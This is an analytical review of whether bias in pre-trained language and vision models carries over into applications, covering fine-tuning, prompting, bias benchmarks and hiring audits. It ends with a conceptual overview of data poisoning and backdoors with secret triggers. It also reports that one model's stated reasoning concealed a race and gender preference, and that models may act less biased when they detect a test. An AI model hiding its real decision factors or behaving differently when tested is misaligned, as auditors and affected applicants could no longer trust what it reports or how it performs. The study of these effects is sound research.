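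The researchers then tried to correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the gap in false positive rates was 46 percentage points. Raising women's share of those images to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points with a small loss of accuracy. Giving more weight to existing images of women, which requires no new photographs, helped less, reducing the gap from 45 points to 17 at the 40% level.

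A similar change helped a model recognize household objects from poorer countries. A model pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from the Global North, had the correct name among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time. A model pre-trained on more geographically diverse images did so 13.1% of the time. Both were fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of which came from the diverse collection used in the test. When the researchers doubled that share, which took about 13 photographs, the ImageNet model's accuracy rose to 21.7%. A deployer that knew what was missing could therefore improve accuracy more with a few photographs than the developer had by changing the pre-training data set.

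Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached a different conclusion from Salman and colleagues because Salman and colleagues froze most of the network. This is only part of the explanation, because the association between people and dogs survived even when Salman and colleagues retrained every layer. The new photographs in that experiment contained no people, so nothing in them contradicted the association. Wang and Russakovsky's photographs included both men and women, and the researchers could adjust how many of each there were.

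One likely reason balancing worked for faces but not for biographies is that Wang and Russakovsky chose attributes that look much the same on men and women. Once gender no longer helped the model predict who had bags under their eyes, it had to rely on the eyes themselves. Biographies of men and women in the same occupation can differ in many ways that remain even when the data contains equal numbers of each.

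### Bias before and after prompting

Most of this early work concerned fine-tuning, but many deployers now only write prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to bias when a model is only prompted. The models tested are also larger than RoBERTa, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and generate text by predicting the next token, as ChatGPT does.

They used the WinoBias sentences, in which a pronoun refers to one of two people with different occupations. To measure intrinsic bias, they had the model continue a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two occupations. They then turned the same sentences into multiple-choice questions, sometimes with worked examples in the prompt. For each occupation, they took how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and subtracted how often the model chose it when the pronoun was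 "she". A positive number means the model treats the occupation as male.

Across 40 occupations, the results before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On questions from BBQ, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and only 0.42 for nationality.

These figures show that the pattern of bias persisted, but they don't measure how much bias remained. The correlation would be exactly 1 even if prompting cut every occupation's bias to a tenth of its original size. The table gives the average size of the bias in percentage points, ignoring its direction.

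| Model | Before prompting | Question only | Question with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon, 40 billion weights | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

In the largest model, prompting roughly halved the bias, while in Falcon it made little difference. (The published question-only results for a fourth model, Mistral, match those of the smaller Llama in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

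Sivakumar and colleagues state that they found correlations and make no claim about causes. But it is harder to find another explanation for their results than for RoBERTa's correlation of 0.43, because prompting does not change the weights and a question without examples adds no training data, so the stereotypes can hardly have come from the deployer. A more serious limitation is that the "application" is the same set of sentences in a different format. A model that links "he" with "physician" when it continues a sentence will probably do so in a multiple-choice question too. The experiment does not test whether the model would also reject a woman applying for a job as a physician.

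### Prompts that try to remove the bias

The same researchers tested several remedies that a deployer could put in a prompt. Asking the smaller Llama to avoid bias reduced its average bias only from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Asking it to explain or reconsider its answers raised the bias slightly, to about 29 points.

Another method replaces words that might trigger a stereotype with neutral placeholders, has the model reason about the facts, and then puts the original words back. This reduced the smaller Llama's bias to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69. In the other three models, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher.

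The researchers also tried asserting the opposite stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation became negative in three of the four models, reaching −0.80 in the larger Llama. That model tended to reverse its stereotypes, which is still a form of bias. In Falcon the correlation was still 0.87.

No remedy worked for every model. Sivakumar and colleagues suspect that models that reason better also respond better to these instructions, since Falcon had the lowest score of the four on a general reasoning test. Four models are too few to establish this, but if it is true, the remedies may work better on the much stronger models of 2026.

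### Removing stereotypes before decisions about income and credit

The most direct way to test for transfer is to reduce intrinsic bias and see whether decisions become fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues did this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2026), using three language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They asked the models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with the possible answers "women" and "men". Llama 3.1 gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 78%.

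They then retrained each model to minimise

loss = −λ₁U + λ₂L + λ₃G + λ₄N

U is −log of the probability of the stereotyped answer, and L is −log of the probability of the opposite answer. The minus sign in front of U means that training makes the stereotyped answer less likely, while L makes the opposite answer more likely. G is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so minimizing it brings them closer together. N measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The λs set the weight of each term. G turned out to be essential, because a standard method without it drove the stereotyped answer in the Gemma 2 model from 81% to 0%, which replaced one bias with its opposite.

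After this treatment, the researchers fine-tuned the models to predict from short written descriptions whether a person earns over $50,000, has a job or is a good credit risk. The table compares the gap between the stereotyped and opposite answers with the resulting gaps in demographic parity between men and women, before and after treatment. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Income gap | Credit gap |
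|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 56.0 → 5.9 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 61.4 → 9.2 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 | 41.8 → 2.9 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

Removing nearly all of the measured stereotype reduced the income gap by at most about a point. Incomes in the data differ between men and women, so a model that learns to predict them accurately will show a gap regardless of what it previously associated with women. The credit gap changed more, but inconsistently, halving in Phi-3 and more than doubling in Llama 3.1. The credit data set is small, so chance may explain much of both changes.

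The treatment reduced fairness in four of 27 comparisons across three measures. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, had described the improvements as consistent. Demographic parity and equalized odds each improved in eight of nine comparisons, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if improvement and worsening were equally likely. But this calculation ignores the size of the improvements and treats the comparisons as independent, although they reuse the same three models and data sets. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that less intrinsic bias always means fairer decisions.

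Their most interesting result comes from a different set-up, in which they froze the language model and trained a simple classifier on its representations. They also tried a remedy that a deployer can apply, adding a copy of each training example with the gender swapped. On the employment data, the gaps in demographic parity were:

| Model | No treatment | Stereotypes removed | Gender-swapped copies | Both |
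|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |

Each remedy did little alone, but together they removed about 80% of the gap. One would expect this if the pre-trained model and the new data were each enough to produce the bias, as with the toxic comments. But on the income data, both remedies together reduced Llama 3.1's gap only from 30.2 to 28.8 points, and they made almost no difference when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 itself on the employment data.

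### How the adaptation method changes the answer

Differences in how much of the model the deployer changes explain much of the conflict between the experiments. Prompting changes none of the model, and the pattern of bias persists. Retraining only the last layer leaves the underlying representations unchanged, and bias often persists in this case too. Retraining the whole network can overwrite a bias, but only if the new data include cases that contradict it.

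Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, is a useful check on this explanation because it can change the whole network, but most of its training data is about other things. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the occupational biases of base and instruction-tuned models and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two versions of Mistral and 0.98 between those of Falcon. The average size of the biases fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and barely fell in Falcon.

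A recent paper, *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), however, found no statistically significant correlation in 28 comparisons between bias in CLIP itself and bias in applications built on it. The researchers built ten systems that describe images and answer questions about them, each combining a different version of CLIP with the same language model. CLIP's biases might have been expected to survive, because the researchers froze both models and trained only a small connector between them.

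Ramos and colleagues tested only ten systems, so a correlation had to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The strongest was 0.61, and they could easily have missed a moderate effect. But they also found a reason why differences between the CLIP models might disappear. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training, because every connector had learned to produce outputs suited to the same language model. The experiment only looked for differences, so a bias shared by all the CLIP models could still have passed to the systems built on them. Ramos and colleagues cite Ghate and colleagues (2025), who found that CLIP's biases did affect results when people used it without further training.

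A developer can often predict how deployers will adapt its model even if it can't predict what they will use it for. If it sells access only through an interface, most of its customers will write prompts, and they will get whatever bias the model has. Few of them will have the data or expertise to remove it. If the developer releases the weights, some deployers will retrain the model thoroughly, but the developer can't count on them having data about the people for whom the model makes errors. In both cases, reducing intrinsic bias most helps the deployers who are least able to reduce it themselves.

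### Labels, free text and the type of model

Sivakumar and colleagues stress that earlier studies mostly used models like RoBERTa, which fill in gaps, whereas their own models predict the next token. The type of model probably matters less than the method of adaptation. Cao and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, fine-tuned both types and found little sign of transfer in either. Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned next-token models and found only small effects on income and employment decisions. No experiment here varies the type of model while keeping the adaptation method, task and measure the same, so the separate effect of model type remains unknown.

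The kind of output an application produces may matter more. A model that writes freely can fill gaps with associations from pre-training, whereas a classifier can only choose among labels that the deployer's data define. Arzaghi and colleagues cite a study of text summaries by Ladhak and colleagues (2023) as evidence of a stronger link between intrinsic and application bias. The study looks at summaries that give someone a nationality that fits their name but isn't in the article. *AdvSumm* (2025) reports that BART, an older summarising model, made such errors significantly more often for Asian nationalities than a version trained to resist them.

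Classifiers can also inherit bias from a pre-trained model, as with the toxic comments. Feng and colleagues (2023) studied how political bias in training data affects a model and then its ability to detect misinformation. But a developer has more reason to worry about intrinsic bias if the model will mostly write text than if it will mostly supply features for classifiers with plenty of training data.

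### Measures that create or hide a connection

Some disagreement comes from how studies measure bias. Cao and colleagues measured intrinsic bias by comparing the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, but measured application bias by having a separate classifier judge generated text. A weak correlation between these measures may mean that bias does not transfer, or just that they measure different things. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using one measure throughout, but this made their application test so similar to the intrinsic one that a strong correlation was likely.

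Even a single measure of bias can give different results on different data. Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 versions of CLIP by gender bias on a collection of photographs. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall was the most biased on photographs of guitars. A developer that chose it for its low overall bias could have made bias worse for a deployer with a music website.

Training can also change what a model writes more than what it has learned. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* uses the same neutral prompts to compare gender information in a model's internal representations with bias in its text. Training the model to behave well reduced the bias in its text but did not remove the gender information from its representations. This may be enough for deployers who use the text, but it is less reassuring for those who train their own classifiers on the representations.

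A developer can test whether bias transfers as Arzaghi and colleagues did, by reducing the intrinsic bias, adapting the original and treated models in the same way, and comparing the results. It doesn't need to show that a particular intrinsic test predicts bias in applications, which is a separate question. It could repeat the comparison with prompting, a frozen model and full fine-tuning on a few important tasks, such as hiring and lending. This would not cover every use, but it would show which kinds of deployer benefit when the developer reduces bias and which still have to correct it themselves.

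## Whether tests before release predict bias in use

Most developers publish a score on a general test of bias when they release a model. Google and Anthropic both reported results on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, and described a lower bias score as an improvement on earlier models (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in Language Models*). OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5 also mentions BBQ, according to *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026), while DeepSeek's report on its third model contains little or nothing about bias.

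A deployer could use such a score to choose between models, but this works only if the models rank in the same order on the test as in the application. A deployer that has already chosen a model could use the score to find where it is likely to go wrong. For that, the test only has to bring out the same stereotypes as the application, even if their strength differs.

### Early comparisons

Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) studied word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. They measured intrinsic bias in English and Spanish by comparing how close words such as "he" and "she" are to other words, such as names of occupations. They then used the embeddings to build systems that resolve pronouns and detect hate speech, and found that the intrinsic measure did not reliably correlate with bias in those systems. Cao and colleagues found their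 weak correlations in 19 language models, mostly variants of BERT and GPT-2.

These models are now very old, and the comparisons are between a measure of a model's internal numbers or word probabilities and a measure of its behaviour. A test of behaviour before release might predict bias in use better.

### A short test against three realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues examined whether tests before release predict bias in use, focusing on stereotypes about gender and occupation. Their standard test, adapted from a public collection called BIG-bench, gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and records the probability of each possible next word. They added up the probabilities of 11 male words, such as "he" and "boy", and of 11 female words, then scaled the two sums to total 1. They used the 40 occupations from WinoBias, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers.

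Let m and f be the male and female shares for an occupation. Let s be the share for the gender that holds most of the jobs in it, and a the share for the other gender. The three measures are averages over the occupations:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

A high neutrality score means a model is far from neutral, despite the name. A model that always writes about men scores 1 on neutrality, 1 on skew and 0 on stereotype. A model that always writes about the majority gender in each occupation scores 1 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype. The measures can therefore rank models differently even when they use the same data.

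The researchers then gave the models three longer writing tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a user persona (a character sketch that designers use when planning a product), and a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task. The researchers classed each text as male or female by the majority of its pronouns, which let them calculate the same three measures for every task.

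They tested nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the word probabilities that the standard test needs, so the comparison with that test covers only the other seven models. The table shows the correlation between the models' ranks on the standard test and their ranks on each realistic task.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
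|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Lum and colleagues used the standard test to pick the least biased of the three Llama 2 models, and its choice matched three of the nine realistic results, as expected from random choice. When they used it to pick from all seven models, its choice matched none of the nine. Random choice would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time, so the standard test did no better than chance, but not clearly worse.

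Seven models are too few to show that the test is useless. A rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship. But a developer that wants customers to rely on a test has to show that it works, and these results don't show that.

The realistic tasks did not predict one another either. The average correlation across all nine models was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. Making a test more realistic therefore doesn't make its results apply to other uses. For example, a publisher of children's books would learn little about bias in generated stories from even a careful test of user personas.

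### Where a model's stereotypes lie

The standard test did better at showing which occupations a given model stereotypes, except in bedtime stories. Lum and colleagues compared results across the 40 occupations within each of the three Llama 2 models, using ten wordings of every prompt. On the stereotype measure, the correlation between the standard test and the realistic task was between 0.67 and 0.89 for personas and language exercises, but between −0.65 and −0.20 for bedtime stories.

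Lum and colleagues give little weight to the high figures because most of their other comparisons across occupations gave correlations closer to zero. The correlations were also much lower when they paired a single wording on one side with the average of ten on the other, which is hard to explain if the relationship is robust. Still, the high figures are consistent with the finding by Sivakumar and colleagues that a model's pattern of occupational bias persists when the model is prompted.

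*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) offers similar evidence. It introduces BiasLens, which measures bias from a model's internal representations, and compares the results with a common measure of bias in outputs. For two Gemma models from Google, the correlation was close to 1. The paper calculates the correlation separately for each model, so it shows that BiasLens can distinguish a model's stronger associations from its weaker ones, but not that the method can rank models. The output measure is also a test, so the comparison doesn't show whether BiasLens predicts bias in an application.

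Lum and colleagues list several limits of their work. It covers one kind of bias and two genders, and its prompts are less varied than those of real users. They did not measure effects on people, such as whether a story changes what a child wants to become. They also did not validate the three tasks for practical decisions, and they advise a teacher who cares about gender balance to test the exact use intended. They left out BBQ, the test that developers use most, because its multiple-choice questions are hard to turn into longer tasks, so their results don't show how well it predicts bias in such tasks.

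### BBQ against tests from nine fields

A set of published scores that includes BBQ comes from Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*. They gave eight models 12 tests from nine fields of use and weighted each result by how much harm a biased answer could do. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. If s is a model's fairness score on a test, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight, then

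HALF = 100 × Σ ws / Σ w

A model that scores 0.5 on a medical test and 0.9 on a chatbot test gets a weighted score of 60 out of 100 for the two, compared with a plain average of 70. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgment. For example, they note that translation belongs in the most severe group when the text is medical.

The table gives some of their results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is fairer. BBQ is one of the chatbot tests. The plain average comes from the 12 individual scores.

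| Model | BBQ | Recruitment | Legal cases | Plain average | Weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76 | 71 | 28 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 68 | 33 | 48.6 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 | 51 | 43 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| o4-mini | 55 | 71 | 21 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 67 | 40 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 38 | 47 | 78 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 37 | 22 | 78 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
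| Llama, 1 billion weights | 23 | 13 | 75 | 42.5 | 43.3 |

Mekky and colleagues report that weighting the tests by harm changes the ranking of models substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place. This seems to be a mistake, because the "unweighted" figure they published for each model matches its score on BBQ alone, not the average of its 12 scores. With the correct averages, weighting only swaps two pairs of adjacent models. GPT-4.1 falls because of its scores on the other 11 tests rather than the weighting.

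Because of the mistake, the comparison is between BBQ and a broader set of tests, which is more relevant to a deployer. BBQ does fairly well for recruitment, where the rank correlation across the eight models is about 0.8. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the three small Llama models and the rest, which most employers would notice without a test. For legal cases the correlation is about −0.7, so a law firm that chose by BBQ would tend to get one of the worst models. This may be because the small models predict legal outcomes poorly for everyone, which can look like fairness when the measure compares groups.

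The weights are more useful to a developer than to a deployer. A developer that doesn't know its customers can use them to decide which faults to fix first, although they leave out how often people use the model in each field. A law firm already knows its field, so the legal result is more informative to it than an average that includes film recommendations.

General tests also give conflicting results. *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings from seven measures of bias across eight models and nine collections of text. Measures of the same type often varied independently of each other. HONEST, which measures hurtful completions of sentences about identity groups, was unrelated to measures of toxicity. Models from DeepSeek tended to reverse the rankings that most other models produced. A developer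 could therefore choose the measure that gives the most flattering result without reporting anything false.

### One model, four kinds of prompt

The same model can give opposite results on the same measure. Vladimirova and colleagues used four kinds of prompt to have Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They then counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords. The table gives the highest rate among the four religion and gender groups.

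| Kind of text | Highest rate of stereotyped keywords |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on an incident at work | 13% |
| Human resources memo | 4% |

Suppose an auditor flags any group whose rate exceeds 5%. The auditor would flag all four groups when testing with stories and none when testing with memos. Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that two audits of the same model can both be technically correct and still produce opposite verdicts.

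Part of this contrast comes from the threshold. There were 200 texts for each group and kind of prompt, so 4% is 8 texts, and 11 would trigger the alarm. Running the same prompts again with different random seeds moved one of the rates between 9.4% and 12.5%, so chance alone could push the memos over the threshold. Chance couldn't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 23%, but stories may contain more colourful language about everybody. The alarm responds to how common the keywords are, not to differences between groups, and those differences were small when the researchers combined all four kinds of prompt.

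The results still make it hard to give one verdict on a model, because a company that writes memos and a company that writes fiction would get different amounts of stereotyped language from the same model. An average of the two amounts would be wrong for both companies.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that every published claim about fairness should come with a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, the groups compared, the sampling settings, the scoring method and how refusals were treated. Many tests discard refusals, but a model that declines to answer questions about one group more often than another is treating the groups differently. In response to the possible objection that such cards encourage box-ticking, the researchers say that a card makes the choices behind a test visible without defining what is fair. They admit that a developer could still pick convenient prompts. The card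 would mainly help deployers see whether a published test resembles their own use of the model.

### Two hiring studies that point in opposite directions

Researchers have tested for bias in hiring more thoroughly than in any other use, largely by copying an experiment from economics. They change only the name on a résumé, so that it suggests a different race or gender, and see whether the result changes.

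Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, did this with 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and 120 names. They used three embedding models, which turn a whole document into a list of numbers. All three derive from Mistral 7B, a general language model. If r is the list for a résumé and j the list for a job description, their similarity is

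similarity = (r · j) / (|r| |j|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for the overall size of the numbers in each list. An employer could use this measure to shortlist the résumés closest to its job advertisement. The researchers checked whether the groups appeared equally often on such shortlists.

Across 27 combinations of three models and nine occupations, White-associated names had a significant advantage in 23 (85.1%), and female-associated names in only 3 (11.1%). In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage every time.

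The percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was. They also depend on how common the names are in ordinary text. In one set, the researchers chose white-associated names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black-associated ones, to match the US population. They found that changing this ratio could reverse which race had the advantage in most cases. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was. That would still harm applicants with unusual names, but it would call for a different remedy.

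Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in the other direction. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. They asked chat models whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs, and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the open-weight models showed a racial gap of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added the name and location of a real company, such as Meta, with a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, Mistral Small's interview rate was 11 points higher for Black candidates than for white candidates with the same résumés. The gap was between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

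An employer could hardly predict how the details interacted. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

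The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Wilson and Caliskan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Measures similarity between two documents | Answers yes or no |
| Type of model | Embedding models | Chat models |
| Jobs | Nine occupations | Information technology |
| Information about the employer | A job description | Company name, location and culture |
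| Instruction against bias | None | Four versions, with results averaged |
| What the headline figure counts | Cases with a significant preference | Percentage points of interview rate |
| Usual advantage | White-associated and male names | Black and female candidates |

The difference in model type is a likely reason for the change of direction. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, and this training may overcorrect. Embedding models are trained to place related documents close together, which does not specifically correct stereotypes.

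Later work gives this explanation some support. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 13 chat models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest, favoured white and male candidates. Its rate of positive decisions was 1.9 points higher for men. Claude 3 Haiku's was 5.8 points higher for women, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no measurable gender gap. Models that leaned towards Black candidates also tended to lean towards women, as one would expect if the same training caused both. But no experiment has changed this training while keeping everything else the same, so the cause remains uncertain.

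A developer that ran only one of these tests could have warned employers about the wrong group. Both uses are realistic, since one employer might rank résumés by similarity and another might ask a chatbot for a decision.

### Newer models and the layout of the test

In 2026, researchers began to vary test design on purpose. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid under names that suggested different races and genders. When models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants got 0.09 points more than white claimants. When models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below white claimants, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants. These effects were small, but their direction depended on the format.

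Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several claimants. Most models split the money equally when the requests differed only in the names. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121 when the requests also described different situations. Lukk suggests that the models may detect that the obvious comparisons are tests and show less bias in them. Some of the increase could be noise, however, because Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation therefore raises the average, and there is more of it when the requests describe different situations.

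In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every application appeared under each of 40 names, and the models rated it, accepted or rejected it, or ranked it against three others. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the chance that some would look significant by luck. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black-associated names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white-associated names, against an overall rate of 56%.

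Finding no bias is informative only if the test could have detected it. The researchers therefore planted disparities in the triage rankings. Their method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. For hiring, they collected enough extra rankings to rule out a penalty for Black-associated names as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but they couldn't rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage.

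A candidate's place in the list also mattered. Candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect for any demographic group in standardised terms. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, although the paper's title suggests that the layout of a test matters more than demographic bias. An employer can deal with the order effect by shuffling the list.

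Vohra and Ravikiran also compared applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied these applicants every time, just as they did when only race differed. Ties between otherwise identical applications are therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference, since the applications may give no basis for ranking one above the other.

One of their checks nearly produced a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black-associated names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on the five-point scale. This was because they had mistakenly assigned more of the Black-associated names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points. Less careful testers at a company could easily have published the first figure.

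This experiment hardly overlaps with Karvonen and Marks's, so its results don't refute theirs. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts with no company name or culture, which is close to the simple setting where Karvonen and Marks also found very little bias. None of these studies tested the 2026 models with the company descriptions that led to bias in 2025. The newer models may have improved, or the simpler test may have missed the bias again.

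Comparing groups can also miss effects that all named applicants share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés without names as a control. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a man or a woman. A Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either kind of name. An employer using either model on a mix of named and anonymous résumés would treat the two unequally, even if a test found no difference between men and women.

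Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed research on hiring tools and found that 75% of results came without any estimate of variability. Variability matters under the 80% rule, which checks whether the ratio of two groups' selection rates is at least 0.80. Suppose the ratio averages 0.85 across many employers and follows a bell curve. About 16% of employers will fall below 0.80 if the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 31% will if it is 0.10. An employer can't judge that risk if the developer publishes only the average.

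None of these hiring experiments followed real applicants to see who got a job. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) finds the same gap in the evaluation of generative AI generally. The experiments show how a model's answers change with an applicant's name, but a recruiter may override them, as judges sometimes do with risk scores.

### Editing group information inside the model

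Because the effect of a prompt was so hard to predict, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations instead. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text. They looked for a direction in these numbers that separates the groups, then removed the differences between the groups along that direction.

For each layer, the method works as follows:

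1. Run the model on texts that are alike except for a person's race, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Whenever the model runs, replace each activation v with v − (v · u − b)u.

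If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit sets everyone's value along that direction to 2, whether it was 2.7 or 0.8, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits to every token in every layer.

They tested four open-weight models with 12 to 27 billion weights. The edit usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell least for Mistral Small, by 0.1 points, and most for the smaller Gemma 3, by 3.7 points. In settings that had shown no bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

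Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from artificial descriptions of people, which a language model had written for many kinds of decision. They then applied these directions to real résumés, with companies and hiring rules they had not used in the calculation. The edit worked even on résumés without names, where mentioning a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse had been enough to produce a gap.

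This is good evidence against the view that only deployers can fix bias. The edit requires no knowledge of the employer, the job or the wording of the prompt, so a developer could prepare it before release. It may also be more dependable than deployers' instructions against discrimination, which stopped working once the prompt described the company.

The developer needs to know which attributes should not affect the decision. It is fairly clear that race and gender should not affect hiring, but this is not clear in medicine, so a developer could supply the edit as a setting that each deployer can choose to switch on. Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

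The edit also does not guarantee fairness. It removes one direction for each attribute, and information about the group may remain elsewhere in the activation. In Shen and colleagues' face recognition model, for example, a simple adversary could not recover gender, but a more flexible one could. The experiments cover only Black and white candidates, men and women, and jobs in information technology. They also do not show whether the method works on the much larger models that companies sell through an interface. If it does, deployers of those models will need the developer to apply it, because they cannot access the activations.

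## Security weaknesses that applications inherit

Reuse can spread a security flaw as well as a bias. If a thousand companies build on one pre-trained model, a hidden fault in it may reach all thousand products, although none of the companies put it there. Four kinds of weakness can spread this way:

- Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data from which a model learns.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd word or a sticker on a road sign, is in the input. An attacker can create one by poisoning the data or by changing the weights directly.
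- Sensitivity to misleading inputs is a weakness of honestly trained models. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input lead the model to a wrong answer.
- Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, which attacks the computer of anyone who opens the file.

*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether the attacker interferes during pre-training, fine-tuning or use. Attacks with misleading inputs belong to the last group, since they don't require tampering with the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares such inputs to bugs. The image classifiers that still reacted to yellow circles after fine-tuning had inherited a weakness of this sort. An attacker who knows which public model a product uses can download the model, search for inputs that fool it and try them on the product.

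### How a backdoor differs from a bias

Unlike most inherited bias, which arises accidentally from the training data, a backdoor is deliberate, and whoever plants it can choose a trigger that ordinary tests will miss.

A backdoor, which makes a model change its answer when someone enters a secret word, is a fault in any context. A developer can therefore know that it is wrong without knowing how anyone will use the model. By contrast, whether a rule against applicants without a driving licence is wrong depends on the context.

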